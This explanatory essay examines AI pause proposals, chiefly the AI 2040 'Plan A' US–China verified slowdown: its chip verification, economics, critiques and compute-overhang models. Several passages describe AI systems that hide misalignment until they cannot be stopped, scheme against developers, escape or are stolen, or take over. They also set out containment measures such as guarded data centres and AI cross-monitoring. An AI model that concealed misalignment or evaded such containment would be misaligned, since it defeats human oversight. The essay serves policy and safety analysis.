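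*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) has a similar rule but counts a different downside of waiting. It compares how much a month of research would protect later development with the danger during that month from AI that already exists. That danger matters for a late pause because a system just short of superintelligence is the most dangerous kind to keep on a server. It could escape, or somebody could steal it. During a pause at today's level, the existing system would be less dangerous, but researchers would have less to learn from it.

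### Could anyone stop there?

Bostrom accepts that competition limits what the leader can do, since its lead is only a few months. Most leads would be long enough for his 3.6-month pauses. A pause of 1.3 years would outlast both the lead that American companies have over each other and the 6 to 12 months that Amodei estimates they have over China. Even if everyone paused, the lead could shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that both sides obey, in which the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start but less than six months after two years.

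The leader would also have to recognise when to stop, at a time when its newest system is worth the most money and rivals are close behind. Christiano argues for slowing down earlier partly because he has doubts about that decision. Bostrom's model leaves this problem out because it gives one decision-maker full control over the launch date.

Bostrom suggests a limited agreement if the race is too close for one side to stop alone. The United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

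## A ten-year delay by treaty: the US–China deal in AI 2040

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The delay begins with a stop to training much like the one Bostrom suggests. The scenario is a recommendation, though its authors think governments probably won't follow it. Rodriguez and Cox report that they give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) cites a range of 3–15% from one of the plan's supplements.

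According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the American government in the scenario makes only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically and try to thwart the United States when they have a reason to. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and contributed to the scenario, calls it a wish list. The scenario tests whether a delay could work if a US president wanted one, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a president will want one.

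### From the 2029 deal to the 2040 restart

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 US election. In 2029, with companies close to automating AI research, the US president proposes a deal and China accepts. All new training runs stop, but companies can keep serving customers with existing models. The two governments use this time to count chips and install devices in each other's data centres to detect new training. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its compute, and most of the world has joined the agreement, now called the Consortium.

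The 2029 stop ends once these checks are in place. From 2030, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek resume training models, but only up to a capability ceiling. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate. In 2035, AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the ceiling.

The pause that begins in 2035 lasts about five years and happens because nobody knows how to make a more capable system safe. By then the two countries have solved the problem they faced in 2029, which was that neither could tell what the other was doing.

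| Period | Training of more capable AI | What has to happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Stops completely | Each side can check that the other isn't training in secret |
| 2030–2035 | Continues under a ceiling that both sides raise together | AI reaches top-expert level |
| 2035–2040 | Stops at top-expert level | Researchers learn to make AI systems they can trust |
| From 2040 | Resumes slowly towards superintelligence | |

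AI 2040 chose top-expert level because, it argues, people could still contain such a system even if it were misaligned. Scott Alexander describes how on Astral Codex Ten. The AI systems run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves for USB drives. AI systems from other companies and countries watch each one and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Alexander doesn't think these measures would contain a superintelligence.

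The contained systems then work on alignment. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve it. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do it in a few years, provided they were aligned and not deceiving anyone. That condition is hard to meet because alignment is the problem they are supposed to solve. Under the plan, the systems start with work that people can check, and people trust them with more as the evidence improves.

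In 2040, regulators gradually loosen the limits on development, and governments hand over so much to AI systems that people could no longer shut them all down. If researchers haven't solved alignment by then, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely.

The project's forecasts are now earlier than the scenario's dates. *AI 2040* assumes that companies would fully automate AI research in 2030, so a deal in 2029 comes just in time. Hamamoto reports that in September Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. The project's later forecasts are earlier still. If these forecasts are right, a deal in 2029 would come too late. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready, so an earlier deal would probably have to start with public declarations and visiting inspectors.

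### What the extra years are for

Plan A has four principles: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible.

Kokotajlo thinks a few months are too short because a very capable, misaligned system might realise that it was misaligned and hide this until nobody could stop it. Developers couldn't find and fix the fault afterwards, unlike OpenAI, which fixed its security after the Hugging Face attack. He also thinks developers would have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some training runs. Some safety methods would also slow training down, just as seat belts and airbags make a car more expensive.

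*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than how much effort goes into safety and how much speed or money developers can give up for it. In the estimates Hamamoto reports, AI takes about six years under Plan A to get from automating coding to being able to take over, compared with about one year in a race. The difference in safety effort is much larger. Plan A allows for a million years of safety researchers' work, compared with 200 in a race, and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety.

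The transparency principle is more radical than anything Amodei has proposed. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR employee, explains that anyone could see almost everything an AI company's researchers see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay secret. At present, METR has to justify each question it asks a company, which can redact its answers. A friend of the blogger compared this to checking a building's security with no blueprints and having to ask the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

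Under Plan A, researchers at rival companies could check each other's work for unsafe methods. They have the expertise to recognise such methods and a commercial reason to complain about them. Companies and governments would also find it much harder to train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them. But companies would lose trade secrets worth enormous sums, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

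Plan A gives up that lead partly to keep any one company or government from controlling the world's most powerful AI, as a small committee did in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Once the methods are public and nobody may race ahead, other companies and countries can catch up, and by the mid-2030s many of them offer top-expert-level AI.

The fourth principle, reversibility, deals with the compute overhang. Kokotajlo estimates that if the deal collapsed, countries could have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when they signed it. The Consortium therefore steers progress towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms, because governments can't take back a published idea the way they can destroy a data centre.

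Each side builds its new data centres where its rival could reach them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, to make sure they would be destroyed if the deal failed. The United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would wreck the chips before they could. China could likewise try to seize the American data centres. A government that broke the deal would therefore lose the compute it had hoped to race with. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

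### How each side would find the other's chips

Neither government has to trust the other's word. Astral Codex Ten describes three steps for checking it.

1. The two countries take joint control of new chips. The few companies that design and make advanced AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them. The factories may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides watch the deliveries.
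2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC lead to most of the others.
3. They move all the chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country check that the monitoring equipment works and nobody has tampered with it.

Hamamoto reports that companies that have bought computing power equal to more than 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, must declare their chips first. Within a year, the two governments have accounted for every company with the equivalent of more than about 2,800 H100s. Satellite images then help find some of the missing chips, and governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest.

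According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries, rather than a world regulator, would check that it did. Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in daily contact.

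Alexander writes that the two countries could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, leaving about 1.5% untraced, while the scenario's main text puts the hidden share at no more than about 1%. The plan assumes that a government might use all the chips it hid to train a dangerous military AI. Hamamoto equates 2,800 H100s with 0.001% of the world's compute, so 1.5% would be about four million H100s.

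A secret project with four million hidden chips would soon have far less compute than the open projects, and AI research depends heavily on how many experiments researchers can run. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034, about 14,000 times the hidden stock. The AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion (a very fast takeoff) that gave their owner a decisive advantage. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement added that most chips probably fail after about five years. The secret project would then need new ones from factories with many inspectors on site.

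The ten-year figure comes from a model, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that members of the team that built it had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. One difficulty is that transparency would help cheaters, because a secret laboratory could read everything the open ones published and would need only to copy their methods with fewer chips.

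### Why the authors would not wait longer

One reason to end the pause after about ten years is that the secret project with the hidden chips gets closer to success the longer the pause lasts. AI 2040 gives more weight to the risk that the deal will collapse. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades. Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If governments did nothing useful for fifty years and the deal then collapsed, they would be back in the same race.

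Chips and algorithms also keep improving. A model that needs a data centre the size of a city today might need only a university's computers in twenty years. Inspectors could not find every computer of that size, and governments could prevent such progress only with very intrusive controls or by slowing the whole economy. Alexander adds a reason that the main text leaves out, which is that people face other risks while they wait, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks this reason alone would justify a somewhat longer delay than the others do, but still decades rather than centuries.

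These reasons are hard to reconcile with the promise that the pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. A treaty can allow an indefinite pause, but it can't stop the hidden project or make inspectors better at finding small computers. If researchers were still stuck in 2045, the Consortium would have to choose between building a system it didn't trust and relying on checks that were getting weaker.

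### The plans that the scenario rejects

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with other choices a US president might make in 2029. Eli Lifland estimated how each would turn out, and five of the authors gave odds that it would happen. Hamamoto reports these figures:

| What the United States does | From automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
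|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: agrees on a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Plan B: sabotages China's AI projects and uses the longer lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+: slows its own companies by law | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: leaves it to the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
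| Plan D: lets its companies race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, only in the conclusion that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. AI 2040 rejects Plan B mainly because sabotage could start a war. It says Plan C would give safety teams too little time, and that companies would probably lose control of their AI under Plan D. All five authors consider Plan D the most likely.

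Lifland estimates that a domestic law could substantially reduce the risk of a takeover even without China. Moving from Plan D to Plan C+ raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 20 percentage points, while moving from Plan D to Plan A raises it by 47. Even under Plan A, there is an estimated 30% chance that people avoid a takeover but still don't get a great future, for example because a few people end up with most of the power.

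Of the alternatives to Plan A in AI 2040, Plan S, an indefinite halt to more capable AI, is the closest call. AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A, but expects even a well-run halt to collapse within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would by then have had only weaker models to study, so the race would resume with less safety progress than under Plan A.

Kokotajlo gives Plan A roughly a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe even if governments adopt it, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". The authors' individual estimates of an AI takeover under the plan are higher, at 19–30%, perhaps because they don't expect every takeover to be a total catastrophe. Kokotajlo argues that every alternative is worse. He thinks that under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on people.

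### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thinks the plan assumes too much about American politics. In the scenario, political leaders have accepted by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy must therefore be part of China policy. The commenter argues that most politicians today see AI and China as separate issues and find the idea of superintelligence absurd. If they did come to believe in it, they might take over the AI companies, an option the scenario leaves out.

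Investors would be another obstacle. A LessWrong commenter expects a huge stock market crash when the two governments announce that all training must stop, because nobody would know when it could resume. The AI companies would then have plenty of allies in opposing the deal.

The authors' odds already allow for much of this. Alexander's answer is that governments make big changes in a crisis, so someone should have a worked-out plan ready before one comes. The AI Futures Project has also changed its view of where to begin. In August, it wrote that the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first and invite China to join later. According to Hamamoto, the options it suggested include:

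- a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including those that companies use only internally
- a rule that companies spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety work that outsiders can inspect
- a rule that they automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier

In September, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that the leading companies spend around half their compute on AI research and development. He thinks cutting this to about 10% would slow the race considerably. He argues that China would slow too, because its developers learn so much from American models and methods. This cut would need no treaty, so the political objection applies less to it than to the original scenario. But it would produce something like Plan C+, and the larger benefits that Lifland estimates depend on China's cooperation.

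AI 2040 argues that China would agree to the deal because it is losing to the United States. Its leaders share many of the fears of American leaders, and they would be better off with a tie that both sides enforce than with an American victory. A LessWrong commenter objected that this treats China as a single actor. A deal could make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer and still weaken Xi Jinping and the people around him, who would make the decision. Another commenter answered that these leaders would be in even more danger if the United States built superintelligence first.

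That answer is persuasive only if Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence is close and that the United States will get there first. It also makes the deal harder to defend in Washington, because the more China gains from a tie, the more the United States gives up. To accept the deal, an American president would have to fear losing control of AI more than losing the lead, and Trump's main argument against slowing down is that America must stay ahead.

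### Can the pause hold if AI needs fewer chips?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement objects that the plan controls the wrong thing. The commenter expects researchers to discover a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. If they published it, as Plan A requires, counting chips would no longer protect anyone. The commenter would restrict advanced AI research to people with a security clearance and make it a serious crime for them to share what they learned.

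Plan A in AI 2040 is meant to slow algorithmic progress too. A company that has to publish its discoveries can't profit from them for long, so it has less reason to look for them. According to another commenter, who described a podcast with Romeo Dean, the lead on verification, Dean has since accepted that this incentive is too weak on its own and that regulators must do most of the slowing. Keeping discoveries secret would also be risky, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an algorithm that could run a superintelligence on a few chips, each could use it secretly and neither could catch the other.

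One person in Zvi's collection of reactions replies that huge leaps from small amounts of compute are rare. People have tried for years to copy the brain's design without success. The person who replied would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort going into such discoveries. It might do so from the mid-2030s, because the plan puts billions of expert-level AI systems to work on research, and some of their alignment research would probably improve algorithms as well. The systems would be closely supervised, but the record of human researchers is weak evidence of how often these AI systems would make such a discovery.

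Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, describes a risk that doesn't depend on a surprise discovery. Under the plan, companies may research new algorithms, and the Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Banned techniques and chips would both accumulate. Davidson thinks a company or country that broke the rules could use all the banned techniques at once and have superintelligence within a week. The number of projects able to do this would grow throughout the 2030s.

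The plan's main protection against this is mutually assured compute destruction, but a week leaves very little time for it to work. Monitors would have to notice the violation, governments would have to agree on what it meant, and someone would have to order the destruction before the new system could interfere. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's review, also finds plenty of uncertainty about how risky it is to let compute grow.

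One way to avoid the problem is to have less compute. A LessWrong commenter suggested destroying the chip factories and the machines that supply them, so that a new race would take 10 to 20 years to start. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But hidden chips would matter more. A secret project with 100,000 of them gains little where there are many legal data centres, but it could become very powerful if nobody else had advanced AI.

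### Officials who approve too much

Plan A also relies on regulators to judge each company's safety case. The same LessWrong commenter imagines how this could fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest that the technique may make models more likely to scheme against their developers, and the president has to decide whether to confront other world leaders over an ambiguous test result.

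The commenter doubts that regulators working like this could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, but is more confident that they could control factories and chips. The scenario's appendix on failures describes similar mistakes, with regulators deferring to the companies and officials underestimating a danger because they want their project to succeed.

Transparency is the best available answer to the commenter's story. In the story, the Indian company gets away with a vague paper, but under Plan A outsiders could inspect its training code and repeat its experiments. Competitors would have strong reason to do so, and could expose a weak safety case much sooner than METR can today.

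They could not make an official reject it. The danger is greatest just below top-expert level, where the plan assumes that guards and monitoring can still contain a misaligned system. When people in the LessWrong discussion doubted this assumption, the reply was that the pause should start at a lower capability level if containment stopped working earlier. Regulators would then have to notice the problem in time and halt AI development while it was making their countries rich.

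## Work, income and politics during the AI 2040 delay

The deal in *AI 2040* holds back superintelligence, but most people still lose their jobs to AI during the delay. In the scenario, the US economy grows by 50% in 2032, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. Rodriguez and Cox put growth at about 85% a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the government pays everyone a citizens' dividend.

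These figures are a forecast of what would happen if governments followed the AI Futures Project's recommendation. A reader could support the deal and still doubt the forecast.

### How the machines multiply

A company that opens a second factory today has to find people to staff it, and the population grows slowly. If AI and robots could do every job, including making more chips and robots, the workforce would grow as fast as factories could build it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that growth speeds up dramatically when machines can both replace workers and reproduce themselves. In the scenario, the AI population doubles once or twice a year.

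The governments in the deal limit this growth to one doubling of the economy a year, partly to preserve the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which America's economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If the two started out equal, America's economy would be nine times as large as China's after ten years, and America could easily crush its rival.

Governments enforce the limit by requiring permits for robots and computing power and letting the total rise no more than fourfold a year. Companies can trade the permits. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, the United States is allowed 80 million robots in 2032 and computing power equal to five billion H100 chips. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000. If the robot limit kept rising fourfold a year, it would reach about five billion by 2035, or 15 robots for every American. Output would grow much more slowly than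 the number of machines, so the scenario already allows for some bottlenecks.

The countries also confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that they all monitor. Inspectors try to make sure nobody uses the technology behind a new cancer drug to make a bioweapon. The zones also keep enormous automated factories away from people's homes.

Prices collapse because machines make almost everything cheaply. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that people would feel incredibly wealthy compared with a decade earlier, and that anyone who wanted a new apartment could have one in a robot-built building.

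### What $1.6 million would buy

The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten. Both amounts are in "extreme-deflation-adjusted" dollars, so they measure what the money would buy, and the actual payment could be much smaller.

If the price of a basket of food, clothes, medicine and transport fell from $1,000 today to $50 in 2035, a payment of $80,000 would then buy as many baskets as $1.6 million buys now. But rent in the centre of a popular city would hardly fall, because robots can't make more land there. If it stayed at $5,000 a month, it would take $60,000 of the $80,000.

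The effect is already visible in computing power, on a smaller scale. According to the newsletter Import AI, US spending on computing power rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, while capacity more than tripled each year. At 2023 prices, the 2025 capacity would have cost at least $333 billion.

The table gives a rough calculation of whether the economy could afford the dividend. It assumes that output per person is $100,000 in 2031, a little above today's level, then grows by 50% in 2032 and 85% a year after that.

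| Year | Output per person | Dividend per person | Dividend as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | $150,000 | None | None |
| 2033 | $278,000 | $25,000 | 9% |
| 2034 | $513,000 | Not given | Not given |
| 2035 | $950,000 | $1.6 million | 168% |

If the economy grew this fast, the government could easily afford the dividend in 2033. But by 2035, the dividend would exceed the country's entire output. For it to be only half of output that year, output per person in 2031 would have to be about $340,000.

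The most likely explanation is that the scenario adjusts the dividend for falling prices differently from economic output. The government ties the payment to computing power because most other prices are collapsing. But the limit allows computing power to grow only sixteenfold in two years, while the dividend grows 64-fold. Other accounts also give different amounts. *Plan A by AI 2040* mentions a dividend of $45,000 in 2032, a year before Astral Codex Ten says the payments begin. The $1.6 million is therefore a poor guide to how people would live, although they could still be far richer than today.

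### Politics at human speed

An economy growing by 85% a year would become almost twelve times as large between one presidential election and the next. Kokotajlo expects society to change much more slowly than technology, because voters and legislators would still need time to read, argue and change their minds. He still expects society to change very fast by human standards, because people would be talking to AI assistants that think 100 times as fast as they do.

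He expects today's political factions to break up and new ones to form around different disputes. Many ideologies would fade, and others would form around ideas that AI systems had discovered. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which changed people's religions and politics as well as their incomes. He is much less sure about this than about material wealth, and describes the upheaval as "bewildering and scary" but possibly good.

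The limit on robots could cause an early dispute. *Plan A by AI 2040* raises the possibility that Democrats would demand a strict limit to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth. China and the United States would also disagree about how to divide the permits. Dividing them by population would cut China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to dividing them by how many robots each country already had. The paper also predicts a large shock to employment around 2031 if nobody regulates AI, so a limit in 2032 might come too late to soften it.

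The scenario relies on AI to help people make these decisions. Forecasting systems start to advise voters, politicians and the media, and show convincingly which policies would go well. Astral Codex Ten presents this as the reason a gridlocked political system manages to agree on something as large as the dividend.

An AI adviser that can convince a whole country of a good policy could also convince it of a bad one. The scenario includes a "heavy tax on AI persuasion", but in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it doesn't love this solution and wants someone to work out a better one. It would be hard to write a tax that applied to manipulation but not to honest advice.

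Voters would also have to trust the AI advisers before they could check whether the advisers were honest. In the scenario, companies come under pressure to train "truthseeking" AI in 2033, but lie detectors for AI don't become reliable until 2037. During those four years, people would make some of their biggest decisions, including how to replace wages. The reviewer gives about a 70% chance that lie detection will work in time.

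### Could an economy grow that fast?

Most economists expect much smaller changes than those in this scenario. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports a survey that asked what would happen by 2050 if AI improved extremely fast up to 2030. Economists predicted growth of 3.5% a year and a labour force participation rate of 55%, which means roughly ten million fewer jobs. If the scenario's growth lasted from 2033 to 2039, the economy would become about 60 times as large, which would take about 120 years at 3.5% a year.

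According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists doubt that growth will speed up partly because no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit rates. They also expect bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti argue that slow productivity growth in the tasks people still do holds back the whole economy. In their model, output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, as Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*.

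Suppose machines do 90% of the work in an economy at no cost, and only people can do the remaining 10%, which is essential. Even if everyone moved into those jobs, output could rise at most tenfold. An economy growing by 85% a year would reach that limit in less than four years. The scenario can continue to 2039 only if people's essential share of the work falls below about 2%.

Windfall Trust says the AI Futures Project's economic model treats inherently human work, such as jobs that depend on a personal relationship, as a negligible part of output. On that assumption, the 8% who still have jobs would be doing work that production doesn't depend on. One commenter on the reply to Krier thinks people might pay extra for things made by humans, which could keep more people employed without slowing the factories.

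Other models give results between these extremes:

- MIT's Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18% a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*.
- RAND, a research organisation, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth.
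- In Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the most extreme case has GDP 32% higher by 2030.
- Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth surged more easily than expected in Epoch AI's model of AI automation. They favour moderate optimism.

Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, objects mainly to the timing. He says AI 2040 allows far too little time between AI that can perform a task and robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to fit into a company's work. AI 2040 responds that, under any reasonable model, growth is fast and exponential once AI can run the whole supply chain for robots and chips. It suggests that its critics may really doubt that AI will ever become that capable.

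Krier's objection is strongest for robots. If factories make 20,000 humanoid robots this year, output would have to quadruple every year for six years to reach 80 million in 2032. If it doubled each year, as Cotra suggested it might, it would reach only about 1.3 million. The scenario's robots don't all have to be humanoid, and AI engineers might speed up the work, but growth of 50% in 2032 seems very unlikely. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040*, who accepts most of the project's assumptions, expects 30–60% a year.

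Slower growth would make the delay feel more familiar, and people would probably keep their jobs for longer, but there would be less money for those who lost their jobs.

### Who would get the money?

When AI does the work, income goes to whoever owns the AI. Economists count AI and robots as capital, so as they replace people, capital's share of income grows and labour's shrinks, as Korinek explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to gain the most, capturing much more of the profits than workers or the owners of anything except chips and robots.

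Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments auction the permits and pay the dividend from the proceeds, so the scenario doesn't depend on these owners being generous. For example, 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 per American. That is close to the $45,000 that the review gives for 2032.

A company might well pay this price, because a robot that worked day and night could replace about four full-time employees, who would cost $200,000 a year at $50,000 each. But as robots multiply and prices fall, each robot earns its owner less, so the income from permits depends on governments keeping robots scarce.

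Scarcity gives governments a reason to misuse the system. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asks what would stop the officials who set the limits from creating artificial shortages to collect more money. Krier doubts that permit revenue alone could pay for so large a welfare state. Another reader points out that a government might prefer to spend the money on infrastructure or the national debt, and avoid charging big companies high fees for fear they would leave. A deal that covered every country with advanced chips would make leaving harder, but companies could still lobby for cheaper permits.

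Governments could share the gains in other ways. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing each use of an AI model in the customer's country. A country with many users but no data centres would then get some revenue, whereas permits mainly pay the countries that host the machines. Anthropic has proposed investment accounts that would give people a stake in AI companies, followed by something close to a universal basic income if unemployment rises above its historical peaks. Windfall Trust noted that Anthropic had not promised to share its own equity with the public if it lists on the stock market.

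Whichever method they choose, governments cannot share the gains from AI unless they can measure them, according to research described in Import AI. The newsletter reports that conventional statistics miss most of the growth in AI capacity, so a finance ministry that relied on them could be unprepared when wages and the tax revenue from them fell.

### Would people without jobs keep their power?

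Workers have leverage over governments because they can strike and because governments depend on their taxes. Irwin and colleagues warn that automation could erode the tax base and disempower citizens at the same time. In the scenario, 92% of Americans have no job, so they can't strike, and the government depends on selling permits to a few large companies. People could still vote, but they would have little other leverage if a government ignored the result.

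The AI Futures Project relies on competition among AI companies and on openness to protect people. Kokotajlo compares the openness rules to ingredient labels on food, because they would let anyone find out what values a company has trained into its AI systems. He thinks this would keep large companies from using AI to manipulate elections.

Krier worries more about the state. He argues that governments have caused more of history's horrors than companies have, and that the plan would give governments the tools for deep repression. The project replies that a US president can already take control of a company's production or block it from exporting its models. It adds that under the plan the public would at least see what officials were doing.

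That is a reasonable answer about secrecy, but seeing a bad decision doesn't give anyone the power to reverse it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds almost nothing in the plan about the procedures governments would have to follow when they permit or forbid a use of computing power. The dividend makes this gap more serious, because the same governments would control most people's income. A constitution that guaranteed the payments and had an independent body set the limits would help, as long as the courts could enforce it.

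People would also depend on the deal itself. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project's own analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If it collapsed, the two sides would destroy the data centres built since it began. By 2036 those data centres would hold nearly all the world's computing power, so destroying them would eliminate the source of the dividend and most of the workforce. Voters would therefore have a very strong reason to preserve the deal, and governments would find it much harder to carry out the threat that is supposed to deter violations.

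## How a pause agreement can run out of time

A pause agreement can end when governments lift it or when one of them breaks it. Chip factories usually keep running during a pause, so a country that breaks the agreement in its third year would have much more compute than it had in the first.

### Would progress jump after a pause?

In the 2023 debate, critics of a pause warned that the compute overhang would make AI capabilities jump once the pause ended. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, estimated how large the jump might be. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times as fast after a ten-year pause and 256 times after a twenty-year pause.

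Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from jumps like this. Developers can normally use a well-tested system to help align the next one, which is only a little more capable. After a jump, the new system would be far smarter than any AI they trusted. Governments could make the jump smaller by lifting the pause slowly, but Belrose doubts they would manage it. Countries outside the pause would be catching up, and politicians would face pressure to end it quickly.

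Other technologies offer little support for this argument. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs for a case in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and progress then jumped back to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war. In 1963, a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very fast for two years but still fell short of the old trend.

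The post suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later.
- Investors and students move to other fields during a ban, and the students are slower to return.
- The input improves more slowly when it loses a major customer, and AI is a major customer for advanced chips.

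A commenter on the AI Impacts post replied that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from the same year, adds that even a real jump wouldn't necessarily make a pause harmful. Suppose developers would normally take two years to get from the first dangerous systems to superintelligence, and alignment researchers do their best work in those two years. A pause shortens this period only if developers catch up in less than two years afterwards. According to the essay, a very fast catch-up is unlikely because a pause would also reduce spending on chips, research and staff, and because some of the missing steps must happen in sequence.

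How much AI progress catches up after a pause also matters to the companies. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* predicts a result somewhere between resuming at the old rate and catching up completely. If progress only resumed at the old rate, a leading company that paused alone for a year would lose a year of its lead. If progress caught up, the company would lose much less of its lead, although the jump in progress would make the pause riskier.

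More recently, *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argued that overhang matters little compared with the acceleration that will come when AI research no longer needs people. But the two effects could reinforce each other, because automated researchers could run experiments on all the chips accumulated during the pause.

The replies are strongest against a pause that frightens investors or stops chip production. They are weaker against *AI 2040*, because investment and chip production would continue under that plan.

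### How a rival catches up

An overhang is also a problem during the pause. Each new chip shortens the time a secret project needs, and so the time other countries have to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper from November 2026, the economist Li Gan models this for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

Compute doubles every six months in the model. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles its speed. Research capacity therefore doubles once a year, and it keeps growing during a pause even though neither country is using it to build stronger AI.

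The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by hiring the leader's former staff or copying published methods. Gan calls this learning "diffusion". The follower has more to learn when it is further behind. In the paper's example, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first.

Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead and stops. The follower has been gaining 16.7 points a month, about 13.3 from learning and 3.3 from its own research. At that rate it would catch up in six months, but it has less to learn as the gap closes. After six months it is still 31 points behind, and learning adds only about four points a month. It needs about six more months to catch up, so a leader with a six-month lead can stop for roughly twelve months before losing it.

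For steady research speeds, Gan gives the formula

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning, and u is its initial gain from learning divided by its gain from its own research. With the numbers above, δ is 0.133 and u is 4, which gives 12 months.

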